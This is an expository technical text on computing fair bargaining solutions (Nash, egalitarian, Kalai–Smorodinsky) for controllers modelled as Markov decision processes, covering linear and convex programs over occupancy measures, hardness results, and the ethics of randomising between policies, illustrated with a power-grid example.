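$$\min_{W,\ \lambda \ge 0} \ \sum_s \alpha_s W_s - \sum_{i \ge 2} \lambda_i \tau_i$$

such that, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$W_s - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{s'} \ \ge\ \rho_1(s,a) + \sum_{i \ge 2} \lambda_i\, \rho_i(s,a).$$

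The number $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which party 1's utility falls as party $i$'s guarantee rises. At the solution, $W_s$ is the highest weighted sum of the parties' utilities that any policy starting in $s$ could achieve, with these rates as the weights.

In the example, the south's multiplier is 0.9, and $W$ is 10 for a charged battery and 9 for a flat one. The four inequalities hold, one for each action, and the bound is $10 - 0.9 \times 7 = 3.7$. The policy above reaches this value, so it is optimal. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) proves that the two sides are equal even in certain models with infinitely many states.

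The price is 0.9 because each evening of recharging takes one evening of power from the south and gives the north one the next day, which the discount reduces to 0.9. If the south lowers its demand from 7 to 6, the north's value rises from 3.7 to 4.6. For larger changes, the price gives only an upper limit. If the south lowers its demand to 5, that limit is 5.5, but the north gets about 5.26 because the controller is by then already recharging at every opportunity. Parties can therefore use the price to check quickly whether a concession is worth discussing, but they should solve the program again before signing anything.

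The solution also depends on where the system starts. An ordinary MDP with one objective has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but Tercan and Ozay point out that this can fail under constraints. Suppose the battery is flat on the first evening and the controller keeps its 48% rule. The south's value is then about 6.67, below its guarantee of 7. To restore the guarantee, the controller has to recharge less often, about 41% of the time, and the north gets only 2.7. The start appears only in the dual's objective, so the old dual solution gives an upper bound on the north's value without another optimisation: $9 - 0.9 \times 7 = 2.7$. The bound is exact here but may not be in general, though it was the tightest of the three kinds tested in Tercan and Ozay's numerical comparison.

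So an agreement on a guarantee has to state the starting conditions as well as the number.

### Putting the bargaining rule into the program

Guarantees leave open who should get the surplus. To find the Nash solution, the parties replace party 1's value with the product of all gains. Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, write this product directly in terms of the occupancy measure, as a product of linear functions. The product isn't concave as it stands, but its logarithm is, and it has the same maximum:

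$$\max_{y \ge 0} \ \sum_{i=1}^k \log\Big(\sum_{s,a} \rho_i(s,a)\, y_{s,a} - d_i\Big)$$

subject to the balance equations and any guarantees. A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is at least the average of its values at the two points. The logarithm has this property, putting a linear function inside it preserves the property, and so does adding several such terms together. The feasible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides, which has no separate pockets where a solver could get stuck. Any local optimum is therefore a global one. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) uses this formulation for concave objectives in general.

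Suppose that without a deal the controller stays off and both regions are dark, so $d = (0,0)$. Holding a charged battery never helps, so the program only has to choose $y_{\text{recharge}}$, and it maximises

$$\log(1 + 0.9\,y_{\text{recharge}}) + \log(10 - y_{\text{recharge}}).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $y_{\text{recharge}} = 40/9$, or about 4.44. The north gets 5 and the south about 5.56. The controller always releases a charged battery and recharges a flat one with probability 8/9. The egalitarian solution needs only a linear program, with one extra unknown for the smallest gain. Under that solution, the controller recharges a flat battery every time, which gives both regions about 5.26.

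The Nash program also gives each party's utility an implied weight, equal to one divided by that party's gain at the solution. No achievable outcome has a higher weighted sum than the solution. Here the weights are 0.2 for the north and 0.18 for the south, so an extra evening counts for more in the north, which has gained less. No change can raise one region's value by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Recharging every time, for example, would raise the north's value by about 5% and lower the south's by about 5%.

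The designer doesn't know these weights until the problem is solved, so can't start by running an ordinary weighted solve with them. Even with the right weights, a weighted solve can't pick out the agreed policy, because always recharging and never recharging both have a weighted total of exactly 2, the same as the Nash policy. A standard solver might return any of them. A more elaborate reward wouldn't help, because for any fixed reward on states and actions, some pure policy is among the best, whereas the Nash solution here has to randomise. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* includes a general result of this kind, that for some concave objectives, no fixed reward has the same optimal policies.

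The limit on randomisation still applies. Once the Nash program has found each party's value, a constrained linear program can maximise one party's value while guaranteeing the other parties their Nash values, and its corner solution randomises in at most $k-1$ states.

### Which welfare function, and welfare of what?

Control engineers already build systems that share power, road space and network capacity, often using a fairness formula they picked out of habit. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Welfarist Control Design* that the formula should depend on which comparisons between parties the designers can defend. If they can say only who is worse off, the formula should protect the worst-off party. If they can compare the sizes of gains and losses, it should be a weighted sum of utilities. If each party's utility has its own unknown scale, the only rules that meet three mild conditions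 are dictatorships, in which one party's utility determines the choice. Letting the rule refer to a fixed benchmark outcome avoids this result and leads to the Nash formula, possibly with unequal exponents for parties that represent different numbers of people.

This gives parties who can't agree on a common scale a good reason to choose the Nash solution. However, Hall and colleagues require their benchmark to be worse for every party than any other feasible outcome, as a complete cut-off would be. A disagreement point doesn't have to meet that requirement. In the storm example, the regions' existing arrangement is a reasonable disagreement point, but it gave the south 0.4 and action $a_1$ gives the south nothing, so it would fail as a benchmark unless the parties first ruled out $a_1$ and similar policies.

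There is a further choice to make when decisions repeat under uncertainty. The designer has to add up utility over time, average it over chance and combine it across parties, and the order of these steps can change the answer. Hall and colleagues distinguish four orders. Their example is a controller that twice assigns a task to two parties. A party that does the task alone bears a cost of 10 and the other bears none, while splitting it costs each of them 8. The welfare measure is the larger cost, so lower numbers are better:

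| Larger of the parties' … | Split both times | Take turns | Toss a coin each time | Toss once for who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected costs at each stage, then summed (SCE) | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| actual costs at each stage, then averaged and summed (SEC) | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| expected total costs (CES) | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| actual total costs, then averaged (ECS) | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

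Splitting the task is the best policy by the actual costs at each stage, but the worst by either measure of total cost. In expectation, tossing a coin each time is as good as taking turns, but half the time one party does both tasks.

Like CES, the Nash program above uses expected totals, but it discounts them. Bargaining theory also usually uses expected totals, because it treats a policy's expected utilities as the outcome. With a convex cost function, both measures based on expected costs lead to convex programs over occupancy measures. The measure based on actual costs at each stage leads to a linear program whatever the welfare function, because the designer can compute the welfare of each state and action in advance. For actual totals, the controller must track what each party has already borne. If the welfare function is a weighted sum, all four orders agree.

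Hall and colleagues also tried the four orders on a simulated bus service. The operator committed nine of its 13 buses to a basic service for a city and a suburb, and allocated the other four each day. City demand was sometimes moderate and sometimes high. The goal was to help whichever area had saved less waiting time, over a week and 1,000 simulated runs. The two expected-value measures nearly equalised the areas' average savings, but left a large gap in a week when city demand was high every day. Enforcing fairness day by day gave both areas smaller total savings than any of the other three measures. Parties who agree to the Nash program may therefore get a very unequal outcome in a particular week, even though the program divides expected gains fairly.

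### Large models and models without a discount

These programs have at least one balance equation for every state of the world model, so the task scheduler that Forejt and colleagues tested would need nearly 2.5 million. Each extra battery that can be charged or flat doubles the number of states. Value iteration avoids writing out the equations, but Hall and colleagues explain that it generally can't optimise the welfare of expected totals. It chooses the best action in each state separately, but the value of another evening of power for the north depends on how much the north gets in the model's other states.

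The parties also have to use the same discount factor. If the north discounts by 0.9 and the south by 0.99, each needs its own occupancy measure, and requiring both measures to come from a single policy is no longer a linear constraint.

Without a discount, the expected number of visits to a state may be infinite, so Etessami and colleagues first had to remove some states. They also needed a new proof that memoryless policies suffice, different from the one Chatterjee and colleagues used for discounted rewards. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* establishes a linear program for undiscounted totals without assuming that every run eventually ends.

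Designers can also replace discounted totals with long-run averages, so that $y_{s,a}$ becomes the fraction of time the system spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives the linear program for this case, but only for *unichain* models, in which every pure memoryless policy eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. Even the two-state battery model is not unichain, because a controller that holds a charged battery and never recharges a flat one leaves the battery in its starting state forever.

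## How hard is it to compute each bargaining solution?

The occupancy measure turns the achievable set into a convex region with flat sides. On this region, a computer can find the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions exactly in polynomial time, and can approximate the Nash solution to any desired accuracy. The problem becomes much harder if the parties rule out randomisation, if the goods they share can't be split, if a short description encodes a huge number of states, or if the controller can't observe the current state.

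### Three procedures

For the egalitarian solution, a linear program maximises one extra unknown, $t$, which no party's gain may fall below:

$$\max \ t \quad\text{such that}\quad u \in U \ \text{ and } \ u_i - d_i \ge t \ \text{ for every party } i.$$

In the storm example, putting $u_1 = u_2 = t$ into the two inequalities for the achievable set gives $6t \le 3$ and $8t \le 4$. The largest $t$ that satisfies both is 0.5, so the outcome is (0.5, 0.5).

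Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, uses the same program to check whether any outcome gives every party a gain. If the largest $t$ isn't positive, none does. For example, if the regions claimed fallbacks of 0.4 and 0.6, the largest $t$ would be −0.025, so every policy would leave at least one region below its claimed fallback.

With more than two parties, maximizing the smallest gain may not settle the outcome. Suppose a third region, the east, joins the talks. Controller A gives the north, south and east gains of 0, 1 and 1, and controller B gives them 1, 0 and 2. A lottery that picks B with probability $p$ and A otherwise gives them expected gains of $p$, $1-p$ and $1+p$. The smallest gain is largest at $p = 1/2$, where the gains are (0.5, 0.5, 1.5). If controller C, with gains (0.5, 0.5, 1), is also available, the program may return it because its smallest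 gain is also 0.5, even though the equal lottery over A and B gives the east more and the others the same.

The *lexicographic* refinement prevents this. After the first program, it finds the parties that can't gain more without pushing another party's gain below 0.5, fixes their gains, and maximises the smallest gain among the rest. It repeats this until every party's gain is fixed. Any party with a positive multiplier in the dual program can have its gain fixed, and every round has at least one such party, so $k$ parties need at most $k$ linear programs. Here the first round fixes the gains of the north and south, and a second program raises the east's gain to 1.5.

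The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes one linear program per party to find that party's largest possible gain, and one more to find the largest fraction $t$ of that gain that all parties can get at the same time. In the storm example, the largest possible gains are 0.6 for the north and 0.8 for the south. Putting $(0.6t,\ 0.8t)$ into the two inequalities gives $3.8t \le 3$ and $5.8t \le 4$. The second is stricter, so $t = 20/29$ and the outcome is $(12/29,\ 16/29)$. A lottery that picks $a_3$ with probability 24/29 and $a_2$ otherwise achieves this outcome.

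With two parties, this outcome is always Pareto-optimal. Suppose the north could gain more without reducing the south's gain. The parties could then mix that better policy with a little of the south's favourite policy, and both would gain more than under the supposed solution, which contradicts the choice of $t$. With three parties, this argument fails because the south's favourite policy may hurt the east. In the example with three regions, the largest gains are (1, 1, 2) and the largest common fraction is one half, so the formula gives (0.5, 0.5, 1). Controller C achieves exactly these gains, but the coin toss improves on them. Applying the lexicographic refinement to the fractions restores Pareto-optimality, but the east then gets 75% of its best case while the others get 50%.

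The Nash solution can be computed by solving one convex program. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (Vazirani, 2010) notes that the *ellipsoid method* can solve it to any accuracy, in time polynomial in the number of bits of accuracy. The method starts with an ellipsoid that contains the answer, then repeatedly tests the centre, cuts away a half that can't contain the answer and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. It relies on a *separation oracle*, a routine that either confirms that a point meets the constraints or supplies an inequality that the point breaks. A weighted solve can supply such inequalities. For example, the earlier solve with weights (3, 5) showed that $3u_1 + 5u_2 \le 4$, which ruled out (0.45, 0.55).

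| Solution | What to solve for $k$ parties | Storm example | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, refined | at most $k$ linear programs | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, refined | $k$ linear programs for the best cases, then at most $k$ more | (12/29, 16/29) | (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) |
| Nash | one convex program | (0.5, 0.5) | about (0.577, 0.423, 1.577) |

### Why the Nash solution may need rounding

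For the three regions, the product of gains is $p(1-p)(1+p) = p - p^3$. It is largest when $3p^2 = 1$, so the Nash lottery picks controller B with probability $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577. This number is irrational, so no program that works in fractions can output it exactly. The other two rules avoid this problem because a linear program with rational data always has a rational optimal solution if it has an optimum. Rounding to $p = 0.577$ still comes within one part in a million of the best product. But the parties should agree on a tolerance beforehand, because two correct programs could give different final digits and the parties might dispute which to use.

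With two parties and linear constraints, Vazirani's 2009 paper proves that the Nash solution always has rational coordinates and can be found using only a linear-program solver. Suppose an edge of the frontier lies on the line $g_1 + \alpha g_2 = \beta$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gains. The product of the gains is largest on this line at $g_1 = \beta/2$ and $g_2 = \beta/(2\alpha)$. If that point is on the edge, it is the Nash solution. If it lies beyond one end of the edge, the solution is at that end or further along the frontier in the same direction. In the storm example, the best point on the line through the gentle edge is (2/3, 2/5), which is past the corner on the north's side. The best point on the line through the steep edge is (0.3, 1.5), which is past the corner on the south's side. The solution is therefore the corner between the two edges. Vazirani runs a binary search over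 the slopes to avoid visiting every edge, which matters because Etessami and colleagues showed that some frontiers have far too many edges to list.

Some problems have rational Nash solutions for any number of parties. Vazirani's 2010 paper calls a nonlinear convex program *rational* if, whenever its data are rational and it has a finite optimum, it has an optimal solution in fractions of manageable length. One example is dividing goods that can be split, when each party's utility is a sum of its shares times fixed values. At the Nash solution, each good has a price, and any party that receives some of it satisfies

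$$\text{price of the good} = \frac{\text{party's value for one unit}}{\text{party's total gain}}.$$

Once we know which players receive a positive amount of each good, replacing each price with its reciprocal makes these conditions linear, so they have a rational solution. Vazirani gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds it exactly.

One application is a wireless router that can serve only one user at a time. Its state changes at random, regardless of who is connected, and the users share the time spent in each state. Qualcomm's chips already maximised the sum of the logarithms of the users' utilities. When users could also set minimum rates, the sum became the Nash objective with those minimums as the disagreement point. The existing method then became unstable, because it divided by each user's current gain, which could be close to zero or negative partway through. The same problem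 can arise whenever a Nash program is solved by small improvements. It should help to start from the egalitarian solution, where every gain is positive if an agreement is possible, and to reject steps that make a gain zero or negative.

The other rules lose their advantage when the frontier is curved. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which two parties divide a pie. One party's utility is its share, and the other's is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first party exactly two thirds of the pie, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, or about 0.618.

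### Policies that may not randomise

Some parties won't accept a controller that acts at random. Delgrange and colleagues mention that randomness makes faults harder to reproduce and that people often object to it in medicine. But the value vectors of pure policies, which don't randomize, are separate points. The values between them may not be achievable, so linear and convex programs no longer work.

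Their hardness proof also applies to the grid. Suppose a storm will break one of several lines, and the crew can then restore power to either the north or the south. A pure policy assigns each line to one region, so the north's chance of getting power is the sum of the break probabilities of the lines assigned to it. If the two regions' demands add up to 1, a pure policy can meet both if and only if some subset of the break probabilities adds up to exactly the north's demand. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-complete.

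This difficulty affects all three bargaining solutions. The regions' chances of having power always add up to 1, so if the fallback is that neither region gets power, each solution is (0.5, 0.5) whenever a pure policy can achieve it. Computing any of the three would therefore show whether the probabilities can be divided into two groups with equal sums, which is also an NP-complete question. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 can't be divided this way, so the fairest pure policy gives one region 0.4 and the other 0.6. A controller that may randomise can give each region 0.5 by tossing a fair coin whichever line breaks. Memory wouldn't help, since the controller makes only one decision.

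The lexicographic refinement can also fail. If the only pure policies give gains of (1, 3) and (3, 1), the highest achievable minimum gain is 1, but neither party is limited to 1, because each could get 3 while the other keeps 1. The procedure can't continue because there is no party whose gain it can fix.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many practical models are manageable. Delgrange and colleagues used *mixed-integer linear programs*, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to record which action the policy picks in each state. They approximated the frontiers of pure memoryless policies for 13 benchmarks, some with tens of thousands of states. Many of the benchmarks had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ such policies.

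For models with a fixed number of steps, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) also gives an approximation algorithm with a guaranteed error bound. It maximises one party's value while guaranteeing another party a minimum. The algorithm adds to each state a target, which is the value the first party must still receive. For each action, it sets a target for every possible next state, and the immediate reward plus the average of these targets must be at least the current target. It then chooses the actions and targets that are best for the second party. Rounding the targets keeps their number small, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and in one over the permitted error.

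This approach fails when there is a second guarantee, because even finding a pure policy that meets both guarantees is then NP-hard. This includes the case of three parties where two have exact minimums. Allowing small shortfalls may help. In the example of the broken lines, if each region accepted a shortfall of one percentage point, the computer could round the probabilities before adding them up, which would make the problem easy.

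Difficulty can also come from sources other than awkward sums. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any of the pure memoryless policies most likely to reach a target costs less than a given amount. The proof is a reduction from the problem of finding a route that visits every place exactly once.

Some guarantees remain hard even when policies can be randomised. Suppose the north demands that its outages never add up to more than ten hours, at any time and in any possible run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that optimising under such a limit is NP-complete even when the model has only one state and two actions. Each step is like deciding whether to put another item in a knapsack of limited capacity. The best deterministic policy here does as well as any randomised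 one.

### Things that can't be split

Sometimes the parties have to share indivisible goods, such as forty mobile generators that each go to one region for the whole winter. Three regions can divide them in $3^{40}$ ways, or about $10^{19}$. The problem is easy if the parties accept a lottery and value each generator separately. A region's expected value is then the same as if it received a fraction of each generator, so Vazirani's algorithm for divisible goods finds the Nash solution exactly. The problem is hard when the parties insist on one fixed allocation.

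Researchers studying this case usually set every party's fallback to zero and measure an allocation by the geometric mean of the parties' values, known as *Nash welfare*. Maximising it exactly is NP-hard, and no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 1.069 of the maximum unless every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time (P = NP). *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) raises this limit to about 1.076, but assumes the unique games conjecture, an unproven claim about the difficulty of a labelling puzzle.

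The best algorithms are well short of this limit. Their factor stayed at $e^{1/e}$, about 1.44, for eight years until *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (Viswanathan, 2026) improved it. According to *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), the estimated improvement is about $10^{-80}$, so it matters only in theory.

The older algorithm was based on the equilibrium of an imaginary market for the goods. The new one starts from a *configuration linear program*, which has a variable for each pair of a party and a bundle of goods. The program assigns each party fractions of bundles that add up to one, and maximises the average logarithm of the bundles' values. Randomly rounding these fractions to whole goods lowers the expected logarithm of each party's value by at most $1/e$, but this alone would only match the old factor. Viswanathan observed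 that the worst loss occurs only when a party's fractions of very valuable goods add up to $1 - 1/e$ and everything else is worth little to it. In the simplest such case, the new algorithm allocates the valuable goods first, then gives more of the less valuable goods to parties that did not get one.

These factors give weaker guarantees for bargaining than they appear to. With ten parties, a loss of $e^{1/e}$ in the geometric mean is a loss of about 40 in the product, so one party could get a fortieth of what it would get in the best allocation while the others lose nothing. The factors also depend on the fallback being zero. Suppose two parties assign the same whole-number values to the goods, these values add up to an even total, and each party's fallback is just below half of that total. Both can gain only if the goods can be split into two bundles of equal value. An algorithm with any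 guaranteed factor would have to find such a split whenever one existed, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor unless P = NP. *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) proves that even approximation is NP-hard when goods are worth more together than separately.

The egalitarian version is known as the *Santa Claus problem*, where Santa wants to make the least happy child as happy as possible. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than 2 unless P = NP. *Better Trees for Santa Claus* (2022) calls this the only known hardness result. The best general algorithm has a much worse factor of about $n^{\varepsilon}$, where $n$ is the size of the problem. The constant $\varepsilon > 0$ can be arbitrarily small,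 but the running time, $n^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. *The Submodular Santa Claus Problem* (Bamas, Morell and Rohwedder, 2024) achieves the same guarantee when each good is worth less to a party that already has more.

Some special cases have better guarantees:

- An algorithm described in *Santa Claus meets Makespan and Matroids* (2023) gives every party at least the best possible minimum less the value of the most valuable good. This works well for many small goods, but it guarantees nothing if one good is worth as much as that minimum.
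- For a fixed number of parties whose extra goods bring diminishing returns, *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* lists algorithms that get arbitrarily close to $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best minimum.
- If each good has the same value to every party that wants it, *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (2026) proves that the configuration program overestimates the best minimum by at most a factor of 3.4. The proof shows that a suitable allocation exists but doesn't immediately give a fast way to find it.

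### Large models with short descriptions

Engineers usually describe the components of a world model and let a program combine them, instead of listing every state. Each extra battery with two possible states doubles the number of states in the model, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states can take time exponential in the length of the description.

This can make the problem hard even for one party. Suppose a controller sets many switches one after another, and then a fault hits one randomly chosen line. Each line keeps power if at least one of three listed switches is in the right position for that line. A policy can guarantee power only if one setting of the switches works for every line, and deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

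Short requests from the parties can also require a large computation. If each party wants to reach its own set of target states, the controller may have to remember which sets it has already reached, and the number of combinations doubles with each added party. Delgrange and colleagues report that testing whether a list of such demands can be met is PSPACE-hard, even when policies may use randomness and memory, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of parties. Etessami and colleagues point out that the doubly exponential worst case for requests in linear temporal logic is unavoidable, even with a single formula.

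No approximation works for all compact models, but bargaining solutions are tractable to compute whenever weighted solves are. The ellipsoid method needs only a separation oracle, which a fast weighted solver can provide without listing the states. For example, if a grid has twenty batteries that each serve their own district and don't affect one another, a weighted solve splits into twenty problems with two states each. It no longer splits this way if all the batteries draw on one power station.

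### When the controller can't see the state

The grid controller may not know which lines are down or how much charge a battery holds. An MDP with this limitation is *partially observable*, and its policies have to choose actions based on the history of sensor readings. With one yes-or-no reading per hour, there are more than 16 million possible histories after one day. Finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard even with one party, as *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) notes.

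Lotteries still make the achievable set convex, because parties can also draw lots between policies that depend on sensor readings. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) studies such mixtures for several objectives. The bargaining formulas therefore still apply, but solving each weighted problem may be computationally infeasible. Practical planners usually examine only some of the possible histories, so the value of any policy they find is a lower bound on what the parties can achieve.

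Assuming that the controller can see everything gives an upper bound, since extra information can't reduce what is achievable. The resulting model is an ordinary MDP, so all the methods above apply, but the bound may be loose. Suppose a storm has cut the power line to either the north or the south, each with probability one half, and there is one repair crew. A controller that could see the damage would restore power to both regions every time, so the upper bound is (1, 1). A controller that can't see it has to guess, and the best equal outcome it can achieve is (0.75, 0.75).

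## Why might the parties agree on a lottery between policies?

Suppose the grid has one spare generator for the winter. One policy sends it to the north, giving the north and south utilities of (1, 0), and the other sends it to the south, giving them (0, 1). If neither region gets the generator without a deal, both policies have a Nash product of zero, and a rule that treats the regions alike gives no grounds for choosing between the policies. But if the regions toss a fair coin to choose the policy, each has an expected utility of ½ and the product rises to ¼, so the lottery lets them share a generator they can't divide. Randomisation also keeps the computation manageable, since finding any of the three bargaining solutions can become NP-hard without it.

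### What a draw makes possible

A lottery's expected value to each party is the average of its policies' values to that party, weighted by their probabilities. This makes the achievable set convex, and it means a lottery can meet targets that no single policy meets.

In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour describe a commuter who can cycle to work or take a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants to arrive on time and keep the average journey short. No policy without randomness gives both a better than 90% chance of arriving on time and an average journey below 27 time units. But the commuter can meet both targets by drawing lots between two policies, one that always relies on the train and one that tries the train twice before switching to the bicycle.

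The lottery can also be limited to a few policies. Suppose someone proposes giving each of the three actions in the storm example a one-third chance, which is worth about (0.367, 0.433). This point is inside the achievable set, so the regions can raise both values by the same amount until they reach the frontier at about (0.458, 0.525). That point is on the edge between $a_2$ and $a_3$, so a lottery over only those two actions attains it, with probability 11/12 on $a_3$ and 1/12 on $a_2$.

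The same argument works for any number of parties. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in an $n$-dimensional region of this kind is an average of at most $n+1$ corners. Moving the point out to the boundary puts it on a flat face with at most $n-1$ dimensions, where $n$ corners are enough. So $n$ parties need at most $n$ policies in the lottery, even if the frontier has too many corners to list. Main and Randour prove this bound for all utilities whose expected values are finite under every policy, including probabilities and discounted totals.

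A lottery between finitely many pure policies can fail to match a randomised policy when total utility is unbounded. Suppose one party gains a unit of utility every evening the controller waits, and the other gains only if the controller eventually stops. A randomised policy can be certain to stop and still have an infinite expected waiting time. A lottery between finitely many pure policies cannot do both, because each pure policy either stops after a fixed time or never stops.

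### One draw, many draws or taking turns

Forejt and colleagues' method mixes policies with a single random draw at the start. A controller can also randomise at every step, or alternate between options on a fixed schedule. All three approaches can have the same expected values and still treat the parties very differently.

In the battery example, the controller reached the Nash solution, worth 5 to the north and about 5.56 to the south, by recharging a flat battery with probability 8/9. A single random draw that picks "always recharge" with probability 76/81 and "never recharge" otherwise gives the same expected values. So does a fixed timetable in which the controller recharges the first three times the battery is flat, skips an evening, recharges nine more times, skips another evening, and continues with further skips at suitable points.

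| Way of mixing | North's expected value | Standard deviation | Chance that the north has power only on the first evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw before deployment | 5 | about 1.03 | about 6% |
| A random choice whenever the battery is flat | 5 | about 0.25 | 0 |
| Fixed timetable | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The north should prefer the timetable if it wants to know what it will get. The timetable removes all luck only because nothing else in the battery model is random. The controller also has to store its current place in the timetable. Taking turns requires repeated decisions, and the storm example has only one, so the regions could take turns there only if they agreed on a rule for many storms.

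By Kuhn's theorem, a draw at the start can reproduce step-by-step randomisation exactly if memory is unlimited, including the chance of every possible course of events. But the draw may need infinitely many policies (Main and Randour, *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, 2022). A controller that tosses a coin every evening can produce infinitely many sequences of actions, and infinitely many of these are too irregular for a policy with finite memory to generate. Main and Randour prove that some finite-memory controllers that randomise at each step have no exact equivalent among finite-memory controllers that randomise only at the start. A draw between a few policies can match the expected values but may not match the risks.

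### Guarantees that disappear after the draw

The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery in the storm example gives the regions about (0.41, 0.55) on average, but it picks $a_2$ with probability 5/29. The north therefore has a 17% chance of getting a policy that never restores its power.

Suppose the agreement guarantees the south a probability of at least 0.52. The lottery meets this guarantee before the draw, since the south's overall chance is 0.55. But the draw has an 83% chance of picking $a_3$, which gives the south only 0.5 and so fails the guarantee.

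A constraint that must hold after the draw therefore has to be proved for every policy in the lottery. If every policy gives the south at least 0.52, so does any average of them, but the average can reach 0.52 even when some of the policies fall short. This difference matters most for safety limits. Suppose the yearly risk of the whole grid collapsing must stay below 1%, and a lottery picks a controller with a 0.1% risk nine times out of ten and one with an 8% risk otherwise. The overall risk before the draw is 0.89%, within the limit. Yet one time in ten, the parties would knowingly switch on a controller with eight times the permitted risk. To prevent this, the solver must apply the limit to each candidate policy before mixing them. Because $n$ parties need at most $n$ policies in the draw, the number of extra proofs stays small.

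If the policies may not randomise, the rule leaves the north with nothing, because only $a_2$ gives the south 0.52 by itself. A policy that waits until the night of the storm and then picks $a_2$ with probability 1/15 and $a_3$ otherwise also meets the guarantee, and gives the north about 0.47. But this only postpones the draw, and 14 times out of 15 the south still ends up with $a_3$. So the agreement has to specify when the guarantee applies, for example on the day of deployment or after the controller has chosen its action.

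### Is a fair chance worth anything?

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational, impartial planner should maximise the sum of people's utilities. Such a planner has no reason to toss a coin for the generator, since the sum is 1 whichever region gets it. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected with a similar case, because tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the good to one side.

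Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, explain the disagreement with two patients who have equal claims to one kidney. The kidney could go straight to the first patient, or a coin toss could decide who gets it. Arguments like Harsanyi's rely on *State Dominance*, which implies that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the uncertainty turns out. If the coin lands heads, the first patient gets the kidney under either option, and if it lands tails, the second patient gets it instead, which is just as good. State Dominance therefore implies that the two options are equally good, but Diamond held that the toss is better because it gives the second patient a fair chance. Harsanyi replied that social decisions should meet the same standards of rationality as individual ones.

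Parties who apply the Nash formula to expected utilities implicitly side with Diamond. They are measuring *ex ante* welfare, which depends on what each party can expect before the draw and is ¼ for the coin toss. *Ex post* welfare instead applies the formula to what the parties receive in each outcome, then averages the results. For the generator, this is zero with or without the toss. In the storm example, the product for the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery is about 0.23 before the draw but averages only 0.21 across the two policies it might pick. Using $a_3$ for certain gives 0.25 on both measures, so parties who care about equality after the draw have a good reason to choose it.

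The philosopher John Broome suggested that the description of a lottery's outcomes should include the lottery's benefits. Getting a kidney through a fair procedure would then be a different outcome from getting it through favouritism, and State Dominance would no longer conflict with the coin toss. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but object that Broome's suggestion doesn't settle how to redescribe them, or whether it can be done without contradiction. For an AI policy, the utilities would also have to depend on how the parties chose it, and the parties would have to agree on how much a fair procedure is worth.

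Bradley and Stefánsson also consider people's attitudes to risk. If each patient values a half chance of the kidney at 0.6 of its full value, the toss is worth 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either patient outright, so even a planner who adds up values should prefer it. If each values the half chance at 0.4, the total is only 0.8 and the planner should avoid the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson find that the most widely defended alternatives to expected utility theory can support Diamond's judgement only with rather ad hoc assumptions. They say their own theory, in which people care about chances for their own sake, does better. The parties should check their attitudes to risk before accepting a lottery, because every formula here assumes that a half chance is worth half the full value.

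Another awkward consequence of ex ante fairness is that the same formula would recommend a new toss after every draw. Once the north has won the generator, the value vector is (1, 0) and the product is zero again. To stop there, the parties must treat the south's earlier chance as a reason not to toss again, even though the formula takes no account of it. Some fair policies also need to correct for past luck.

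### Would the loser accept the result?

Whether the parties would honour a lost draw depends partly on what they could get by withdrawing. In the earlier case, the regions' existing arrangement gives them (0.2, 0.4), and the controller attains the Nash solution, about (0.43, 0.54), by picking $a_3$ with probability 13/15 and $a_2$ otherwise. The north expects to gain from this lottery. But if the draw picks $a_2$, the north gets nothing, which is worse than the existing arrangement, so it has a motive to withdraw if it still can.

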